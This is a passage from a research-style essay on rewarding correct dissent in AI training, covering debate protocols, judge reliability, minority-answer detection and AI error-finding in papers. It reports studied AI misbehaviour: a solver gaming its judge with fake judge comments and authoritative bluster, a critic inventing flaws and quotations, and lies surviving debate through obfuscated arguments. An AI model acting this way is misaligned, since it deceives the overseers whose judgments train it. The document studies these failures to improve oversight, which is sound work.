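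Results from Tong and colleagues suggest that rewarding ideas for later citations can come close to rewarding ordinary approval. Their judge, trained on citations, predicted peer reviewers' scores with 88.5% accuracy, higher than its accuracy on citations. The two tests used different papers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But what the judge learned about citations evidently overlaps a great deal with what reviewers like before publication.

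Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, openly train models on journals' approval. They argue that citations are a poor guide to an idea's merit because they also reflect the journal's prestige and the author's connections. Their models instead read a short pitch and predict which of four tiers of journal published the work. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel of journal editors and editorial board members. This shows that the model predicted where work had appeared better than the editors did, not that it would be right when the editors are wrong. A judge trained this way on gastroenterology in 1983 would have learned from decisions like the one that kept Marshall out of his society's meeting.

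Comparing proposals with later papers has a similar effect. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score a proposal by how closely it matches the most similar paper published after a cutoff date. They acknowledge that this favours mainstream or incremental work, and that a good, original proposal can score badly if nobody pursued it.

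A developer might try to correct the bias by rewarding surprise. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used language models to measure the improbability of abstracts from more than two million papers that appeared after the models' training. In the natural and social sciences, surprising papers were over-represented in both the most and the least prestigious 5% of journals. Within the most prestigious journals, they also received fewer citations in the short term. The papers are too recent for their long-term influence to be known, but the split resembles the one that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found over 15 years.

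Surprise does not separate good dissent from bad. On one model's scale of surprise, ordinary research articles averaged 9.15, papers on three lists of the year's scientific highlights averaged between 11.0 and 12.3, and 327 retracted articles averaged 12.09. A bonus for surprise would have been about as large for the retracted articles as for the highlighted papers.

When outcomes vary this much, rewarding the idea that is likely to get more citations puts dissent at a disadvantage. Suppose a conventional idea always gets 20 citations, while a dissenting idea has a 90% chance of getting 5 and a 10% chance of getting 200. The dissenting idea averages 24.5 citations but loses nine comparisons out of ten. A judge that cannot predict which dissents will succeed is most accurate if it always picks the conventional idea, so a generator trained against it gets no reward for dissenting. Having the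 judge predict each idea's average citations instead of the winner would remove this penalty, although the average would be hard to learn because it depends heavily on a few huge successes.

A developer who tests only the ideas that the judge favours will never find out when the judge was wrong to reject one. Testing a random sample of rejected ideas would expose some of these mistakes. If the judge rejects 1,000 ideas and 20 of them would have worked, testing 50 at random would find one on average. The developer could add the results to the judge's training data and count each one 20 times, since it represents 20 rejected ideas. This is practical when a test means running a program for an hour, but much harder to justify when it means a ten-week trial on patients.

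## Debates in which a minority answer can win

In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers to a question. A judge reads the exchange and picks an answer, and the AI that defended it earns the reward. The judge can be a person or another AI, usually a weaker one. Debate gives an unpopular idea an advocate, which it doesn't have when a judge trained on citations evaluates it. The reward also arrives as soon as the debate ends, without waiting for citations or an experiment.

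*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate between AIs as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. In the paper's example, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that a faster passport service takes only two weeks. Each reply brings up a fact the judge had overlooked. An AI that disagrees with experts could win in the same way, by pointing to something the experts have missed.

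### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and fail for others. It can hold only if several other things are true.

The honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a lie. If both debaters are copies of one model, neither should be able to invent a falsehood that the other can't detect. But a debater can build an argument so long that neither side knows where it goes wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an obfuscated argument and explains that the opponent can only guess which step is false. If there are 1,000 steps, the guess will nearly always be wrong. The paper also describes cross-examination, in which a debater may wipe its opponent's memory of the debate and then ask whether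 some statement is true. This should catch an opponent that keeps changing its claims, but it can't locate an error that neither debater can find.

The debate must also narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. Suppose one AI gives a false count of the prime numbers among 1,024 consecutive whole numbers. It must also give counts for each half of the range that add up to its total, so at least one of those will be false. Its opponent picks a false one, and they divide that half again. After ten divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A million numbers would take 20 divisions. Irving and colleagues use this idea to prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle a large class of problems that it could not solve alone.

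Most scientific disputes don't divide so neatly. The case for a bacterial cause of ulcers combined biopsies, patient statistics and the effects of drugs, none of which was decisive alone. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let its opponent attack any part of the summary, but they are unsure whether this works when the evidence as a whole is stronger than the sum of its parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win on questions such as which of two immigration policies is better for society.

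At the end of a debate, the judge must rule correctly on the one step that remains. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no advanced mathematics deciding a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, and the judge checks whether its conclusion follows, without understanding all the words. The researchers admit that this will leave readers uneasy. They also cite belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion.

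Finally, training has to reach honest play and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe one way this could fail. Both AIs learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins.

If lies can survive these safeguards, a judge should infer less from an unanswered argument. In the original proposal, a debater's failure to refute a claim counts as good evidence for it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that, in the worst case, judges could decide only those debates in which one side has positively proved its answer. Peter Duesberg's campaign against the view that HIV causes AIDS shows why this matters. In 1987 nobody could fully explain how HIV infection led to AIDS, so an AI arguing his side could have raised an objection that its opponent couldn't answer and still have been wrong.

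Irving and colleagues tested their claim only in a toy setting. A program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start, so a debate on a scientific claim should begin with each side stating exactly what it believes. The successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s, as when a liar passed off a 5 as an 8. The researchers think this was probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

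### A judge who shares the experts' error

The judge's tendency to agree with the experts is the weakness that hurts a dissenter most. Suppose a judge gives a correct dissenting claim a 5% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 19, and the debate produces evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong. The judge should raise the odds to 5 to 19, a chance of about 21%. The judge has moved a long way toward the correct answer but still finds the consensus more likely, so the judge names its defender the winner and the dissenter earns nothing.

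An AI that can choose which answer to defend will learn from this to choose the consensus. Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer because they don't want to reward either one for defending a falsehood. With a judge like this one, training could end with two AIs that both agree with the judge and have nothing to debate, so they would in effect be rewarded for the judge's approval.

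A developer could require one of the AIs to defend the minority answer, but this would train it to argue for things it thinks are false. The developer could instead reward each AI for how far it moves the judge toward its answer. Raising the judge's confidence in the minority answer from 5% to 21% would then earn 0.16, and defending the consensus would earn nothing unless the judge became more confident in it. Like subtracting the experts' score from a forecast's score, this removes the disadvantage of defending an initially unpopular answer. But a misleading argument that moves the judge by the same amount would earn the same reward.

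A debate broken into small steps can persuade a judge who holds a wrong conclusion but would accept each step of the argument against it. It can fail when the judge is wrong about one of the steps. For example, a judge in 1983 who was convinced that bacteria cannot live in the stomach would have blamed contamination for any bacteria in a biopsy, no matter how many steps the debaters used.

Showing such a judge the biopsy slides might have helped more than further argument. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to reveal pieces of a document or image, provided they cannot fake them. This works only if the evidence exists. In their example, debating how a coin landed is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In 1983 nobody had yet run the trial that later showed ulcers healing once the bacteria were gone. Debaters could have identified that trial as the way to settle the question, but they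 couldn't have supplied the result. Irving and colleagues would therefore instruct judges to reward an AI that successfully argues that the answer is not yet known.

They also suggest using several judges, giving more weight to those with a good record, and training people to judge better. Voting cancels errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors that a whole profession shares.

### Can a debate correct a false belief?

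In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debate can overcome a mistaken belief. They recruited about 690 people and analysed 507 of their responses. They chose ten scientific and technological achievements that many people have not followed, including images of black holes, nuclear fusion in the laboratory, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Each participant first chose between two general statements on one topic, one true and one false, for example that someone has or has not built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one.

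Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On supersonic flight, for example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, each defending one statement in at most 100 words a turn, and participants chose again. In a comparison group, each participant could question a single AI that defended one of the statements, whether true or false.

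| What participants met | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The headline result is that the share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 people in this group, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. But the group started unusually low, and 57.6% of 92 people is not clearly better than chance. The other two debate groups had read the same kind of debate and answered again before their discussions began, so their answers can fairly be included. The gain across all 324 people is smaller but better supported, with the share who were right rising from 48.5% to 58.6%.

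Listening to a single persuasive AI adviser raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate. Having an opponent argue against the adviser prevented this.

The people most relevant to dissent are the 45 in the group of 92 who began with the false general belief. Debate raised the share of them who were right about the specific statement from 20% to 44%, but most of them would still have rewarded the wrong side.

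Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, with mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other runs, the researchers wrote the false general belief into the judge's instructions. The debates then entrenched the error in Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model told to believe something may only be role-playing, so these runs are weak evidence of how a model treats its own mistakes.

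Grouping the human judges into threes and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, while live discussion after the debate added nothing. Among AI judges, discussion mostly produced conformity. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while minority judges with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. A developer who wants to preserve dissent should therefore mix the judges and have them vote without discussion.

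The experiment tested debate under easier conditions than a real scientific dispute would offer. The true statements were established facts, so the debates moved people towards expert knowledge, and the AI defending the truth had probably seen it in training. If the experts are wrong, their error will appear throughout the training text of both debaters and of any AI judge. The participants also were not very confident in their beliefs, with an average confidence of 58 before the debate in the group of 92. A specialist who has taught the standard view for 20 years would be harder to persuade.

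### When one AI disagrees with two others

When several AIs debate and then vote, the answer with fewer votes loses, even if it is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 separately answered 1,754 questions from six standard tests of science, mathematics and common sense, then debated for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%.

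Always siding with the lone model would have corrected 175 answers but made 511 correct ones wrong, lowering overall accuracy by 19 percentage points. Wrong minorities are about 2.9 times as common as right ones, so a selective rule for overturning the majority improves accuracy only if it picks out right minorities at more than 2.9 times the rate at which it picks out wrong ones.

GPT-4o failed this test when it judged the full debates. It overturned the majority in 70 of the 175 cases where the minority was right (40%) and in 94 of the 511 cases where the minority was wrong (18%). It was only 2.2 times as likely to overturn the majority when the minority was right, so its final answers were worse than those from simple voting. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters.

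Their own method relies mainly on how the models argued. It turns each debate into 22 measurements. Ten describe behaviour, such as whether the minority held its position throughout, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe how the votes shifted. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the quality of the reasoning without seeing the correct answer and counts models that changed sides without giving a reason. A conventional statistical classifier, trained on debates whose answers are known, combines the measurements into a probability that the minority is right. The method overrides the majority only if that probability exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 60% to 94% depending on the test.

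This method overturned 39 wrong majorities and 9 right ones. It sided with 22% of the correct minorities and 1.8% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of almost 13. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.7 points because most correct minorities were still outvoted. The method did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were correct. Minorities in those debates often win by pointing to a specific calculation error. On common-sense questions, the method was right 3 times out of 5.

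He and colleagues acknowledge a risk of overfitting, since they chose each threshold using the same predictions they scored the method on. With one threshold for all six tests, the gain was at most 1.1 points. A bigger obstacle to using the method as a reward is that the debaters could learn to imitate the signals it relies on. A model rewarded for looking like a correct minority would stick to its answer and present every argument as new. Most of the nine wrong interventions already involved mistaken minorities that behaved this way without being trained to.

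The method also depends on someone disagreeing with the majority. Even a perfect choice between the majority and minority answers would have reached only 84.3% accuracy, because neither side had the right answer on the remaining questions.

### Training on the judge's verdict

A judge that helps label answers might also supply a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the labels but did not train a model on them. A strong model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic.

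In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved the judge's labels by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. One of the judges that didn't improve, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31% when there was one. With a critic, it tended to summarise what the critic said instead.

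With only five pairings, this explanation is just a reasonable guess, but it fits the problem of the consensus-minded judge, who also decides based on who is speaking instead of checking what they say. A developer can measure both conditions before using a judge for training.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train on the verdicts. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. One Gemini model learned both to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise those solutions. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept the solution six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

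Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments written as if by the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

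This is the best evidence here that debate can make a training reward more truthful. But in early trials the critic wrote very long critiques, which impressed the judge, and it won almost every debate whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to penalise critiques longer than a set limit of 50 to 150 words. They believe that a critic trained this way will learn to exploit the judge by default without some such restriction. However, a short limit also makes subtle errors harder to explain, and many correct dissents need a long explanation.

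The reward rule helps explain the bluffing. When a solution is right, a critic that says so gets almost no reward, while one that invents a flaw and wins a single vote gets 0.125. False objections carry no penalty, which is like setting the penalty for wrong dissent at zero. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. In the labelling experiment by Elasky and colleagues, however, replies made no difference to the verdicts.

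#### The difficulty of persuading a judge of the truth

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether a critic could learn to be both persuasive and right. They trained it on a fixed set of solutions, this time using the correct answers. In one version, the critic only had to say whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this accurately. In the other, it was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its votes were too noisy to learn from.

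So the model could learn to recognise the truth more easily than it could learn to convince a weaker judge of it. Mathematics is also a favourable subject because whether a step is wrong doesn't depend on who reads it. The judge has no such check when the cause of a disease is disputed, so the gap between recognising the truth and convincing the judge of it is likely to be wider. A reward for winning would then teach a model the easiest way to win, which was bluffing in the experiment with the weakened judge.

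### Holding an answer under challenge

A correct dissenter also has to keep its answer when others object. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested two small models on 327 questions and confronted each answer with objections from 17 challengers. They found that both models changed their answers too readily, and that training for accuracy alone improved their first answers but did not fix this.

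Their remedy needs no judge because a program checks the model's work against an answer key. The model answers a question, writes the strongest objection it can to its own answer, rules on whether the alternative answer in that objection is correct, and then answers again. It earns a full point for a correct first answer, usually another for a correct final answer, and 0.4 for a correct ruling. It loses half a point each time it abandons a right answer or rejects a valid correction. The objections themselves earn no points, so learning to mislead doesn't raise the model's score.

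| | Qwen3-8B before | After | Gemma-2 9B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends right when it was right and the challenger wrong | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Ends right when it was wrong and the challenger right | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

The trained models are much harder to talk out of a right answer, but they also reject nearly half of the valid corrections. Even so, they are better at distinguishing good challenges from bad ones than they were before training. Multiplying the odds of success in the two rows measures this ability, and a model that ignores every challenge scores 1. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 6.0 to 9.1 and Gemma-2 9B's from 4.6 to 10.6. The gains also held against challengers not used in training, including much stronger ones.

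Whether this training helps a dissenter depends on how often the dissenter is right. Assuming Qwen3-8B's rates carry over, in disputes where exactly one side is right, training raises the model's final accuracy from 69% to 71% if the model is right in half of them. If it is right in only a quarter, like the lone models in the split debates, training lowers its accuracy from 76% to 62%. Training breaks even when the model is right about 46% of the time. An AI arguing with experts will usually be right less often than that, so it ought to give way more often than one arguing with an ordinary user. A developer could teach this by training on challenges that are right about as often as experts are.

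Abbasloo and Cheng rely on an answer key throughout. Open scientific questions have no answer key, and using one drawn from current textbooks would again reward answers that experts approve of.

### Checking verdicts against later outcomes

Debate is faster than any other reward that can be applied to claims about medicine or policy, but it can reward an answer for being persuasive rather than correct. A developer can limit this problem by checking how often the judge turns out to be right.

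One way to let a minority answer win is to train the judge on known answers. *Learning to Adjudicate* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for Alibaba's online shopping search. Three AI specialists examine how well a product matches a search, looking at its features, the shopper's intent and the company's rules. A separate judge model reads their reports, questions them if they disagree, and gives the final label. The researchers rewarded the judge for correct labels, and it may overrule the specialists even when all three agree. The system was 3.7 points more accurate than a single model trained in a similar way.

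A correct dissenter needs a judge that can overrule unanimous experts. But Shu and colleagues taught their judge to side with annotators, because the labels recorded how annotators had classified the products. Crediting dissent from a profession would require labels based on events, such as whether a replication succeeded or a drug trial met its target.

A developer could start with debates on questions due to be settled within weeks. The judge would state a probability before and after each debate, and the Brier score would show which was closer to the outcome. An overall improvement would not be enough, since it might come entirely from questions on which the experts were right. The developer should also check how often the judge was justified in moving away from the experts. These checks have to continue during training, because a judge that is reliable at first may become unreliable once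 the debaters learn its weaknesses, as the Gemini solver did.

Later outcomes can also correct the reward. Let v be what the verdict pays an AI now, and o what the outcome would have paid, each between 0 and 1. The developer pays v after every debate, then picks one debate in fifty at random and waits for its outcome. For those debates only, the AI receives a further 50 × (o − v). On average the total comes to

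v + (1/50) × 50 × (o − v) = o

On average, an AI that dissents correctly receives a reward of 1 even if it loses the debate, while an AI that wins by persuading the judge of a falsehood receives 0. The correction is zero when the judge was right, so with a good judge this reward varies much less than it would under Hanson's judging lottery. The debaters must not know which debates the developer will sample.

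The correction works only if it arrives before the AI has changed much. If a question takes ten weeks to settle, the developer could withhold the reward until then. But if it takes ten years, the AI would finish training on the judge's verdicts alone. It would have every incentive to learn what persuades the judge, and no correction for debates it won with wrong answers.

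## Paying for errors and anomalies that experts missed

An AI can also dissent on a smaller scale by finding a fault in the case for an accepted claim. It can report a wrong calculation, a faulty step in an argument, or a result that does not fit the theory. It earns a reward if the report is correct, even if it offers no better theory. Checking one calculation is usually far easier than checking a whole theory, so the reward can arrive much sooner.

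In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that encouraged European governments to reduce their debts through austerity. Three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* recounts that he found a key spreadsheet calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries Reinhart and Rogoff had meant to include. Herndon did not need a rival theory of debt to show this. This error and two others weakened the paper's conclusions. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

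Herndon had found an error, which anyone with the text, data or code can check. An anomaly is an observation that does not fit the accepted theory, and its meaning can stay unclear for decades. In the 1840s the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier traced irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unknown planet. Observers soon found Neptune near the place he predicted, so the irregularities were consistent with Newton's theory of gravity. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers again looked for an unknown planet, but there was none. Newton's theory was wrong about Mercury's orbit, which went unexplained until general relativity in 1915.

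### When a report is worth making

False reports need a penalty, like any other incorrect dissent. If the AI receives a reward of V for a confirmed report, a penalty of C for a false alarm and nothing for silence, it gains on average by reporting only when its chance of being right, p, is above C/(V + C). It therefore gains by reporting every suspicion if C is zero, and never gains by reporting if V is zero.

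Reporting faint suspicions is a problem because sound claims greatly outnumber faulty ones. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 claims are faulty. A checker that catches 90% of the faulty claims makes 18 correct reports, but if it also flags 10% of the 980 sound claims, it makes 98 false ones. Only 18 of its 116 reports, or about 16%, are correct.

| False alarms per 100 sound claims | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are correct |
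|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 2 | 18 | About 20 | 48% |
| 1 | 18 | About 10 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 18 | About 1 | 95% |

Catching all 20 errors instead of 18 would raise the share of correct reports only from 16% to 17%, so a developer gains much more by reducing false alarms. One way to do this is to have a second checker examine the reports. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it passes about 16 of the 18 correct reports and 10 of the 98 false ones, which raises the share of correct reports to 62%. The share would rise less if the two checkers were copies of one model, because they would make many of the same mistakes.

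Reports can be useful even if few of them are correct. If checking a report costs $100 and catching an error saves $1,000, any report with more than a 10% chance of being right is worth checking. The developer can give the AI the same threshold by setting C to one-ninth of V.

A threshold also hides errors that a system has noticed. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that reported 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, one per paper. Some of the errors missing from its final review were in its working log. A developer can avoid losing such errors by having the AI attach a probability to every suspicion, scoring those probabilities with a proper scoring rule, and deciding afterwards which suspicions to check.

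### A bounty for human reviewers

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. The University of Bern's *ERROR* applies the idea to published research, starting with psychology. The project has 250,000 Swiss francs to spend between February 2024 and January 2028, and its leaders planned about 100 reviews of influential papers.

Reviewers earn up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors they find are. Authors earn 250 francs for supplying their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Because the basic fee does not depend on finding errors, reviewers have less reason to exaggerate a doubtful one than if they were paid only in bonuses.

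The project has moved slowly. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported one finished review and 12 under way in mid-2024. The project's leader, the psychologist Malte Elson, said in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that it had published four by July 2025. At that pace, 100 reviews would take about 35 years.

Part of the delay comes from the authors, who must agree to a review. In August 2024 Nature reported that authors had agreed for only 17 of 134 selected papers. Some said the data no longer existed or the law prevented them from sharing it. An author who suspects a serious mistake also has a reason to refuse, so the reviewed papers may be better than average.

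Reviewers are scarce too, because they need technical skill, sometimes more than the authors have, and must have no conflict of interest. Many qualified people are doctoral students or junior researchers, who may damage their careers by criticising established colleagues. Ian Hussey, one of the project's leaders, has taught a course on error detection since 2023 to increase the number of qualified reviewers. An AI doesn't face this career risk and can read far more papers, but it still needs the authors' data to check anything beyond the text.

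The reviews have found both trivial and serious errors. In the first review, Russ Poldrack of Stanford found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that his data contained at least one more undetected error. In January 2025 the project announced a major error in a 2018 paper linking police use of lethal force to regional racial bias. The error affected a core conclusion, and the project recommended that the authors seek a correction (ERROR, 2025). The paper's lead author publicly welcomed the process.

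A reader of Gelman's blog asked whether authors might plant mistakes and split the bounty with a friend. Elson and a colleague replied that an author would have to damage an important paper, wait years for it to gather citations, and then hope for a few thousand francs. Authors also can't nominate their own papers or choose the reviewer. These safeguards work better for people than for AI systems, because a model that both writes and checks reports could plant errors without losing anything and find them the same day. A developer therefore should not reward a model for finding errors in text that it or its copies wrote.

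The project also aims to find out whether paying for error detection is worth the money. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues would compare the cost of running the project with the cost of leaving papers unchecked, including later grants for work that builds on flawed results. A developer needs a similar estimate to decide how doubtful an error report can be and still be worth checking.

### How well AI finds errors

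The results of three studies of AI error detection seem incompatible. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for mistakes in published AI papers. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted 713 errors in papers from a machine-learning conference and asked models to locate them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked models whether journal articles contained clear errors of method.

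| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Report any objective mistake | 263 of 316 reports correct (83.2%) |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Find 90 planted mistakes | 60.0% found |
| Xi and colleagues | Locate one planted error that undermines a key claim | 39.1% found by the best model, with ten guesses |
| Thelwall | Say whether an article has "clear errors" | "Yes" for 58% to nearly 100% of articles, depending on model and journal |

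The 83.2% is high partly because the papers contained so many mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues ran their GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 papers, and it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. It counted wrong cross-references and faulty captions as well as invalid proofs. One paper had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. A reported mistake is much more likely to be real when nearly every paper contains several small slips than when one claim in fifty is wrong. Human reviewers judged only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be potentially substantive.

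A second GPT-5 reviewer removed reports that looked like false alarms before any person saw them. The 316 reports came from 60 papers in which the checker had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake, and the researchers themselves judged whether the reports were right. Precision could be lower on a random set of papers.

GPT-5 was also the best model in the study by Xi and colleagues, so the lower score there reflects a harder test. The model had to find one particular error, serious enough to invalidate a main claim, and point to the passage that contained it. With three guesses instead of ten, it succeeded only 19.2% of the time. If it used all ten guesses on every paper, fewer than 4% of its guesses hit the planted error. Some of the other guesses may have pointed to real faults, but the scoring gave no credit for those.

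Thelwall's figures mainly show how readily each model reports errors. In the same humanities journal, GPT-OSS 120B reported clear errors in 58% of articles and Gemma 3 27B in 97%. Thelwall instructed the models to leave out errors they were unsure about, but he didn't penalise false alarms or use a second model to filter the answers. He informally checked 30 articles and found that some of the claims were wrong and others concerned trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex for him to be sure about, and claims of this kind would matter most to a dissenter.

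#### More recent systems

AI has become better at detecting errors in papers since 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested ten models on 91 real errors in 83 papers, and none found more than about 21%. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested 29 of those errors, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them unaided, and Google's tool, which does more reasoning on each paper, would have caught nearly all. The smaller set leaves out other kinds of error, so the two results are not directly comparable.

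Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and also measured false positives on unaltered copies. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Other AI models made many of the rulings on what counted as a false positive, so those rates depend partly on the models' judgement.

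Access to evidence made a large difference in astrophysics. Skepthical, a system that always retrieves the papers an article cites, caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. A claim can become accepted because authors keep repeating a misreading of an old paper, and a checker that reads only the latest article is unlikely to notice.

Training on human reviews helped little. OpenReviewer-8B, which was trained on about 79,000 reviews for machine-learning conferences, caught less than 3% of the planted errors, even in machine learning. Its failure may be partly because it is much smaller than the leading models. But training a model to imitate reviewers also rewards it for writing reviews like theirs, whether or not the reviewers caught the errors.

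In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, at a cost of about 30 cents a paper. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of altering it. In one case he removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. Omissions can mislead a whole field. The 1954 study that found no stomach bacteria, for example, did not use the silver stain that Warren later favoured.

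Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. These studies all looked for faults in papers, so none of them tested whether AI can find anomalies in nature.

### Training a critic

Planted errors are convenient training data because the developer knows where they are and can reward a correct report immediately. But the model is rewarded for finding where the text departs from the original paper, so reporting a genuine mistake in the original counts as a false alarm. Xi and colleagues recognised this risk and reduced it by using only papers that had passed peer review. This makes the test fairer, but it doesn't teach a model to find the errors that peer reviewers miss. Teaching dissent requires real, independently confirmed errors, although planted ones can still teach careful reading.

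The mix of right and wrong examples also matters. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a model to judge whether mathematical solutions were correct. Their data contained more wrong solutions than right ones, and the model learned to answer "False" to everything. If 80% of the solutions are wrong, for example, that answer is right 80% of the time without any mathematics. With published claims, the danger is that a model learns never to object, since it would be right 98% of the time if only 2% of the claims were wrong.

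Yang and colleagues solved the problem by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They also kept only questions with an accuracy rate below 60%, so that the model would focus more on correct answers that were in the minority. For the larger of two models, using the resulting judgements to weight the votes among 16 attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 63.0%, compared with 61.8% for a simple majority vote.

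A critic trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims will overestimate how often real claims are wrong, just as it would if trained on too many famous reversals. If only 2% of real claims are wrong, the developer should lower an estimated 80% chance of error to about 8% before applying the reporting threshold.

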